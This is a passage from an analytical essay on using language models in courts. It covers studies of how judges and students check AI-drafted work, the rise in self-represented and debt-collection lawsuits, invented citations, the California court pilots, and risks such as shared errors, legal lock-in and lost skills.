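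The evidence on writing is also a poor test of correctness. A GPT model compared opinions by the same judge from before and after the training. It chose the later opinion about 59% of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and the specific training, and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with its choices about as often as they agreed with each other, so its standard was similar to theirs. But the judges had submitted the opinions themselves through the course, and may have chosen good ones. Comparing the texts alone also wouldn't reveal fabrications like those in the CorMedix ruling.

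The chat records are more informative about oversight. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked JudgeGPT to explain law, procedure or legal concepts. In about a fifth, they had already decided on the conclusion or output and wanted help producing or editing it. In another fifth, they left more of the judging to JudgeGPT, for example by asking which decision was right or requesting an opinion with little guidance. Compared with the general course, the specific training shifted judges' use towards improving text and summarising, and away from open legal questions not tied to a particular statute or precedent.

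This probably helped even if the judges became no better at spotting errors. A judge who asks for better wording knows what her paragraph is supposed to mean, so she can see whether the meaning has changed, but she often asks an open legal question because she doesn't know the answer. Summaries fall in between, since she can check one easily only if she has read the original.

### Default judgments in Los Angeles

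Only 6% of defendants in debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles respond, so court staff are usually the only people looking for mistakes in the default judgments that follow. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) audited 188 judgments the court had granted to companies that buy old debts. At least three law student research assistants checked each case against guidelines written with the court's judges and attorneys.

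The court should have refused 4% of these judgments altogether, for example because the claim was too old or essential documents were missing. That is only about eight cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2% to 8%. In 10% the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32% it should have made the company correct its papers first. In a random sample of more than 90 requests, the court refused none on the grounds audited, although six had defects serious enough to require refusal.

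These were failures of ordinary human review. Court attorneys have an average of four minutes to check a file of about 55 pages against more than a dozen requirements.

The research team built a Default Assistant using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it finds the relevant pages and copies out the quotations and tables that bear on the question. Software then searches the original documents for each extract and discards any it can't find. This step would remove false quotations like those in the CorMedix ruling. The model uses the remaining extracts to recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with links to the passages.

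Sixty-six law students then reviewed cases, with or without the assistant, after 80 minutes of training. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate (a relative gain of 6.0%) and took 25.9% less time per requirement on average. The table shows how often each group got the requirements right.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
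| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn statement | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request consistent with the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Most of the improvement came from the assistant. Adding a student usually raised its accuracy by only about a point, and the researchers couldn't rule out chance. On the last requirement, students with the assistant did slightly worse than the assistant alone. Someone who wants courts to rely more on models could reasonably ask whether the student was worth including. But without a human checker, the assistant's answers would take effect with nobody to notice an unusual case, and the trial provides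 little evidence about such cases.

Much of the gain in accuracy also came from fewer false alarms about valid cases. When the court should have refused a case, students caught the defect in 8 of 11 reviews without the assistant and 9 of 11 with it. They improved more on judgments that awarded too much money, catching 11 of 18 without the assistant and 17 of 18 with it. These samples are too small to show how well assisted reviewers catch the most serious defects.

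Worledge and colleagues also measured over-reliance. They counted how many of the assistant's wrong recommendations the assisted students corrected, and compared this with how unaided students did on the same questions. The assisted students corrected most of the wrong recommendations, but they accepted some on questions that the unaided students had answered correctly. These losses affected only a few cases per requirement, and were smaller than the gains from accepting correct recommendations on questions that the unaided students had got wrong.

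The accuracy figures imply that about 100 of roughly 1,430 recommendations were wrong and that assisted students made about 90 errors. If the students accepted fewer than half of the wrong recommendations, dozens of their errors must have come from rejecting correct recommendations. Green's concern about misplaced distrust is therefore relevant here too, even though the students could look up the evidence.

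Court staff might do better than the students because they have handled hundreds of these cases, but they might do worse if they lack the explicit checklist and the time the students had, which was up to ten minutes per case. The trial also lasted only hours, and reviewers who find the assistant right day after day may stop opening its citations. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court, which could test this.

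### Trials with future lawyers

Most of the recent trials of AI-assisted legal work have also used students. Worledge and colleagues mention one study with four practising software lawyers, which found that AI saved time, but the study didn't measure changes in accuracy. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), the first randomised trial, is already dated. It found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

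Later tools improved quality more. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, gave students OpenAI's o1-preview or Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, both from 2024. The statistically significant productivity gains ranged from 50% to 130%. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that the quality of work improved substantially on four of six assignments.

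Vincent produced about as many hallucinations as students working without AI, and fewer than o1, according to Law Quadrangle (2025), the magazine of the University of Michigan's law school. If students had caught every hallucination before handing in their work, the choice of tool would not have affected the count. Their checking evidently removed too few errors to make up for o1's lower reliability.

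A newer trial tested how using AI affects people's own reasoning. About 100 University of Minnesota students worked on an unfamiliar problem about restrictions attached to personal property. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a consultant's account of the study, one group used Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarise the law from five sources while the other worked unaided. Both groups next applied the law to a client's case without AI, and then had 20 minutes to revise that work with Gemini.

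Students who had used AI for the summary also did better on the client's case, which they worked on without AI. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* suggests that the AI had given them a better foundation. But in the final revision, weaker drafts often improved while some stronger ones got worse. One explanation is that students accepted Gemini's changes in place of their own better analysis. Another is chance, since a draft that scores unusually well may owe part of its score to luck and will then tend to score lower next time. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it had no group that revised without AI.

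### What helps people check

Links to sources help because they shorten the search for evidence and leave the decision to the reader. In an older experiment with 206 law students, *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues compared highlighting passages in legal complaints with summarizing the complaints. Worledge and colleagues report that highlighting cut the time taken by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting still leaves the reader looking at the source. The Los Angeles trial can't show how much its citations contributed, though, because no group received recommendations without them.

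Citations mainly help checkers catch errors of commission. To catch an omission, the checker needs a list of questions that doesn't depend on what the model mentioned. The students in Los Angeles had such a list, taken from the statute. A list for the speeding case could ask whether anyone was in danger, whether an ambulance could have come in time and whether the driver had a way to call one. The clerk would then have to consider necessity even if the model's draft left it out. Such lists work best for bounded tasks with known requirements. Nobody could write a complete list for a new question about what the law ought to be.

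More time may be the least expensive thing to give checkers. At four minutes each, the 30,000 debt requests that the Los Angeles court can receive in a year take 2,000 hours, roughly one person's full-time work. At ten minutes each, they would take 5,000 hours. That is a small expense for the largest trial court in the United States, and a wrong judgment can lead to garnished wages. Checkers would still need more time if they used the assistant, because students using it took a little over four minutes to check seven requirements, and the court checks more than a dozen.

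Training seems most useful when it changes what people ask a model to do. JudgeGPT's course moved judges towards tasks they could check, and that change may last longer than the effect of a warning to be careful. Telling the next reader that AI was used, as Addleshaw Goddard requires, would also help. Neals's clerks could have been more suspicious of the intern's research if they had known the intern had used ChatGPT.

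Checkers can also form their own view before seeing the model's answer. Green cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm after making a preliminary decision, though the experiments predate today's language models. A judge could write two sentences on the driver's defence before opening the model's draft. If the draft disagreed, she would know where to check most carefully. She would also have to test the draft against her first view, since some of the Minnesota students began with strong work of their own and still ended up with something worse. To save time, a court might reserve this method for difficult cases and a random sample of the rest.

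Software can help with some checks, but its false alarms create more work. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, put errors into 1,300 short excerpts from legal briefs and asked models to find them. GPT-5, working as an agent, caught 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are right, was only 55.0%, which implies that around six in ten warnings were false alarms. Newer models may do better, but a lawyer who gets used to dismissing false alarms could easily dismiss a correct warning.

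A court could use the same method to test its own staff. Each month it could insert known errors, such as a false quotation, a missing exception or an invented party, into a few drafts, and remove any that reviewers missed before the drafts went further. The results would show which mistakes reviewers catch and whether they become less careful over time. They would also provide the evidence that Green wants agencies to produce before they promise human review.

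## What careless adoption could do to courts and to moral judgment

A court could test its own reviewers by planting errors in drafts, but that wouldn't show what happens when litigants, companies and courts all start using models within a few years and adapt to one another. Some critics think these combined effects are the larger danger because nobody can forecast them. Crootof (2019), in *Cyborg Justice*, calls them "second-order structural side effects" of combining human judges with AI.

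A tenant uses a chatbot to sue her landlord, a judge with more lawsuits to decide relies more on a model's drafts, and other judges later cite the rulings that judge signs. Each of these steps can be reasonable. Testing the drafting tool on a hundred old cases wouldn't reveal any of them.

Taken alone, the argument from unforeseen effects would count against almost any new technology, and such effects can be good as well as bad. The argument is more useful when someone names a mechanism and looks for evidence of it. It is strongest against careless adoption. A court adopts a model carelessly if it hasn't tested the model on the task, doesn't tell the people affected, or has no practical way to return to working without it.

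### More lawsuits from people without lawyers

The best-documented change is in who brings lawsuits. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million American federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For nearly two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, when there were 41,490 such cases, up from an average of 23,210 a year up to 2022.

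The growth came from people who sued without a lawyer, while the number defending themselves without one fell slightly. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is much of the work. Patent and securities cases barely changed.

These cases also generate more work. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, the court's record of each filing, order and hearing, in the first 180 days of a case. For self-represented cases begun in the second quarter of 2025, entries per court were 158% above their earlier average. Entries per case rose by 38%, so the number of cases per court must have risen by about 87% (2.58 / 1.38 ≈ 1.87), which contributed more to the increase than the rise in entries per case.

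Yet the cases took no longer to finish. Courts may have had spare capacity, or judges may be giving each filing less attention; the records don't show which. Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal trial judge in Minnesota, has called AI-assisted filings "an existential threat to the federal courts", according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*. His description seems too strong for the evidence so far.

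Shah and Levy don't claim to prove that AI caused the increase. To see whether people were using AI, they ran detection software on 200 complaints from each year since 2019, including complaints by lawyers. The software flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises the detector and the neglect of other causes, such as rising household debt and the federal government's retreat from enforcing consumer and civil rights law. Debt is a poor explanation for the increase in people suing, because those who fall behind on payments are usually the ones being sued. Weaker enforcement is more plausible, since people may sue when an agency no longer does it for them. The objection that nobody had tested the detector on legal text is less persuasive, because the 800 older complaints were such a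 test. However, relatively few of them were written by people without lawyers, so the detector could be less reliable on filings by that group.

*Artificial Access to Justice* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports a similar rise, from 11.33% to 16.94%, among people suing without a lawyer. This helps confirm the increase but not its cause.

It is also unclear how much the newcomers gain. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and dismissals by a judge rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500. Fewer than 1% ended in a clear win. Levy said in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that it was therefore uncertain whether people were getting more substantive justice. The extra settlements presumably gave some people money or a remedy they wouldn't otherwise have had, but the increase in dismissals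 was more than twice as large.

### Debt buyers

Companies can also use AI to sue more people. Debt buyers purchase unpaid debts cheaply and often sue to collect them. One of them, LVNV Funding, filed nearly five times as many cases in 2025 as in 2019 in the four states with data, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026). LVNV accounted for 23% of the 2025 filings.

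The New York Times' *It’s Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026) reports that the National Center for State Courts has suggested AI may have contributed to the increase in debt collection lawsuits, but this is still only a suspicion. The Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom told the newspaper that technology helps debt buyers analyse large batches of accounts, which makes small debts worth pursuing. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025) notes that other kinds of civil case didn't increase in the same way. Either cheaper filing or record consumer debt would explain this difference.

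The danger exists whichever explanation is right. Few defendants in these cases respond, and attorneys at the Los Angeles court have about four minutes to check each request for a default judgment. If requests doubled and staffing stayed the same, they would have about two. So a company that automates its filings can weaken the court's checks even if none of its documents are false.

### Judges' time and a ruling that spread

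False citations take up judges' time more directly. In a Texas case, a lawyer's brief cited only one real decision, which the other side had supplied. Bloomberg Government quotes the judge, Marina Garcia Marmolejo, complaining that her busy court had few resources for "ferreting out erroneous AI citations". In a Connecticut case in Charlotin's database, the opponent had no lawyer to spot three invented citations, so the court had to investigate them itself.

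UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts more than 220 federal cases in the first quarter of 2026. If each took ten hours of court time, they would total about 2,200 hours, or full-time work for four or five people that quarter. That is a small burden for a system that receives around 300,000 new civil lawsuits a year. Judges may spend more time than that checking citations that turn out to be sound, since they now have a reason to check.

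An error in a ruling can do more damage than one in a brief, because other people rely on rulings. Judge Neals's ruling in the CorMedix case stood for about three weeks before he withdrew it. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that by then, lawyers in another securities lawsuit had cited it to support their case. They agreed to withdraw the citation after their opponents pointed out some of the errors. The second lawsuit, against Outlook Therapeutics, was in the same federal district, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025).

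This was a near miss because lawyers, not a court, cited the ruling. A judge who relied on it might never have read the older decisions it misdescribed. Withdrawing a ruling doesn't correct later rulings that cite it, so someone would have to find and reconsider each one. The law professor Christina Frohock warned in Cronkite News (2025) that invented cases could enter court orders and affect real disputes.

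### The California pilots

It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a court is adopting AI carefully, as two California courts show. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) reported in May that the superior courts of Los Angeles and Riverside counties were testing a tool from the company Learned Hand. The tool uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to draft orders and write research memos.

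The Los Angeles contract is worth about $314,000. Six judges there and their research attorneys were using the tool mainly to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings in civil cases. Riverside had a $10,000 agreement and had given seven attorneys access, but they weren't using the tool to draft tentative rulings.

Litigants learn very little about this. Both courts' policies require disclosure only if generative AI wrote a document entirely, so a judge who edited a model's draft wouldn't have to mention the model. Neither court would tell CalMatters whether plaintiffs knew about the tests. A Los Angeles spokesperson said staff tested the tool outside live cases, on motions judges had already decided. But the contract permits live testing, and the court's executive officer described judges using the tool to help draft tentative rulings. The officer's account is compatible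 with the spokesperson's only if those drafts were for old cases.

The Los Angeles contract also covers criminal defendants' motions to exclude evidence and convicted people's motions for relief. A judge who spoke anonymously feared that courts would treat the tool's analysis as a reference point and "get stuck" to it. The court's executive officer said the court wouldn't extend the tool beyond civil cases without evaluating it first.

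The pilots are small, and Los Angeles reviews the tool every quarter, so both courts could still end them. Their testing is harder to assess, because Learned Hand says it tests for accuracy and bias but hadn't published any results, and Los Angeles officials wouldn't describe in detail what would justify using the tool in criminal cases. Disclosure is the weakest part of the pilots, and testing doesn't require secrecy. Researchers working with the same Los Angeles court have published the error rates of its debt-review assistant.

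### When every judge makes the same mistake

If many courts adopted the same tool, they would tend to make the same errors. Suppose 1,000 judges face the same legal question and each has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. If their errors are independent, about 50 will be wrong, and the number will nearly always fall between 30 and 70. Now suppose all 1,000 defer to one model with the same 5% chance of error. There is then a 5% chance that all of them will be wrong, and otherwise none will be.

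Judges are more likely to defer to the model some of the time. If a share *d* of them defers and the rest decide independently, the expected number of wrong rulings when the model fails is 1,000 × (*d* + 0.05 × (1 − *d*)). When the model is right, the expected number is 1,000 × 0.05 × (1 − *d*).

| Share of judges who defer | Wrong rulings if the model is right | Wrong rulings if the model fails |
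|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Half | 25 | 525 |
| Four-fifths | 10 | 810 |
| All | 0 | 1,000 |

Over many questions, every row averages 50 wrong rulings per question, but the rows differ in how easily people can find the mistakes. If 50 judges are wrong, a losing party can appeal and cite the 950 rulings that went the other way. If all 1,000 agree, a lawyer who thinks they are wrong has no ruling to cite, and appeal judges who consult the same model may agree with it too. However, a shared mistake is easier to correct once someone finds it.

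The example exaggerates the contrast, because judges' errors aren't independent. Judges study similar textbooks, and in the car-accident experiment many of them leaned towards the same wrong rule. If a better model failed on only 1% of questions, full deference to it would also reduce the average from 50 wrong rulings to 10. Many people would accept a small risk that every judge would be wrong in return for that, at least for parking fines.

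Courts could reduce that risk by having 50 of the 1,000 judges always decide without the model. If the model failed, about 47 of those 50 would still reach the right answer, and an appeal court could see that their rulings conflicted with those of the other judges.

### Small errors that add up

Shared errors can be subtle. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, describe what they call "careless speech". A model produces it when it confidently gives an answer that is mostly right but contains a small inaccuracy, leaves out a serious disagreement or presents an opinion as fact. Each answer may misinform one person only slightly, but they argue that the larger harm builds up as people repeat these errors and gradually lose a shared and reliable body of knowledge.

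For example, a chatbot might tell a million drivers that an emergency excuses speeding, without adding that the defence may fail if an ambulance could have come in time. Few of them would have reason to notice the omission. But the belief might spread until people took it for common knowledge, and some would rely on it.

Friends and television dramas have always spread simplified versions of the law, so the fair comparison is with what people believed before chatbots. People could end up better informed overall even if every answer contained a small mistake. Wachter and colleagues give early examples of the harm but don't measure it, and say a full account isn't yet possible.

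Wachter and colleagues also worry that errors in models' output will return to models through training. They cite image generators that got worse when researchers repeatedly trained them on a mixture of their own output and real images. They also cite the Scots-language Wikipedia. An American teenager who didn't speak Scots wrote much of it by replacing English words one at a time, and when Wachter and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots, it too produced something like English in an accent. The original errors were human, but the case illustrates how a trusted source could pass mistakes on to a model.

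Court rulings are also a trusted source, so if judges publish opinions that models drafted, later models may learn from them. If Posner is right that models learned their formalism from published opinions, opinions drafted by such models could strengthen that formalism in the next generation. This is conjecture, and developers could avoid some of the problem by choosing their training texts carefully. But they would need to know which rulings a model had helped to write, and they couldn't learn that from policies like those in the California courts.

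### Law that stops changing

Crootof worries most about what she calls "technological–legal lock-in". Judges usually change the common law in small steps, and new judges replace those who retire. Turning a rule into software can fix one reading of it in place, because the software costs money to rewrite and officials get used to it.

Suppose a traffic court's software reads an exemption for "emergency vehicles" as covering only vehicles with sirens. Clerks uphold fines on that basis for years, and few drivers appeal such small fines, so a judge who might have extended the exemption to a neighbour's car never gets the case. According to Crootof, keeping a person in charge may not help, because reviewers tend to look for unusual results. A result that has become unfair because social attitudes changed will still look routine. Reviewers may also face more criticism for rejecting the software's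 recommendation than for accepting it.

Lock-in can be useful. Societies deliberately make constitutions hard to change, and they might want to use software to protect some rights in the same way. Crootof objects that a company, or whichever legislature is in office, would choose what to protect.

Crootof wrote in 2019, and part of her argument is weaker for language models, because changing an instruction to a model can take minutes and suppliers update models often. A court may have the opposite problem if its tool starts giving different answers although nobody has decided to change the law. But contracts and staffing can make a tool hard to abandon. If a court has let half its research attorneys go, cancelling the software won't bring them back. Crootof supports her case with analogies, such as highways that kept American neighbourhoods segregated, rather than examples of courts that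 tried and failed to give up a tool.

### Skills that people stop using

People who rely on a tool can also lose the ability to work without it. Crootof cites airline pilots, who became worse at interpreting unusual data and keeping track of their position after autopilots arrived. Junior lawyers learn to recognise useful cases partly by reading ones that turn out to be useless. If models do that reading, a firm may save money now and find in ten years that few of its partners can tell when a model has misread a decision. Lawyers would then find it harder to fulfil a duty to check the model's work, just as firms came to depend more on that checking.

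In the Minnesota trial, using AI first seemed to help students' later unaided work. That is a reason to doubt that relying on AI weakens lawyers' own skills, but a single assignment can't show what years of practice would do. A law firm could find out by randomly assigning some trainees to do their first year's research without AI, then testing all the trainees without it. Firms may not run this test, partly because clients might not want to pay for the slower group's work.

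Everyday moral thought could suffer in a similar way. The moral understanding that Hills values presumably grows as people work through cases. People who ask a chatbot to settle every quarrel get less practice at this, though they may get more if they ask it what the other person might be feeling. The effect probably depends on how people use the advice, and there is no long-term evidence on it.

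People's moral views could also become more alike. A friend, a grandmother and a colleague often give different answers to a moral question, which forces the person asking to think about why. If all three consult the same chatbot, that person may hear the same answer three times and mistake it for independent agreement. If the answer is wrong, nobody has the authority to overrule it the way an appeal court can overrule a lower court.

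### What waiting would cost

Supporters of faster adoption can reply that the present system also harms people. The additional self-represented cases brought hundreds of extra settlements each quarter, and the JudgeGPT trial suggests that models may help judges reduce backlogs. Charlotin, who has catalogued more false citations than almost anyone, told Bloomberg Government that AI has still improved access to justice. Caution harms claimants who wait two years for a hearing, but databases of AI errors do not record that harm.

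Institutions have also adapted to some of the early problems. According to the UNC Law Library, the legal databases that took in an invented case after *Mata v. Avianca* now have a process for handling invented cases. The test of the Default Assistant in Los Angeles suggests that courts can use AI to cope with the large number of debt cases.

A ban wouldn't keep AI out of court, because litigants would go on using it. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) argues that judges who never experiment with these tools will be poorly equipped to question work that others produce with them. A ban may also lead a curious clerk to use AI through a personal account. In the survey of 112 federal judges, about 20% formally prohibited AI in their chambers, and nearly a quarter had no official policy.

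Ho and Martin also show what courts could gain. In a 2010 dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer listed federal officials whom the president could remove only for good cause. A research tool from Ho's laboratory at Stanford found 93% of them in under an hour, plus at least eight that he had plausibly missed. One was the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose protection from removal the Supreme Court later struck down. But when Ho and Martin had Claude Fable 5 analyse public comments on a federal rule, it wrote a useful memo from only the top ten results of each search, and a judge who read just the memo wouldn't have known what was missing.

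One recommendation is a secure test environment, controlled by the courts, where judges can compare models, using only public records at first. Contracts would stop AI companies from keeping what judges type, because those companies may appear in court. Stanford runs a similar service for nearly 40,000 people and spends tens of thousands of dollars a month on models.

A court could try a model on old cases for three months while its staff continued their work, then introduce it in a few courtrooms and tell the parties it was in use. People waiting for a hearing would wait a few months longer at most, which weakens the argument that testing takes too long. Skipping the tests would save them that time, but if the model then failed, the court might have to reopen their cases.
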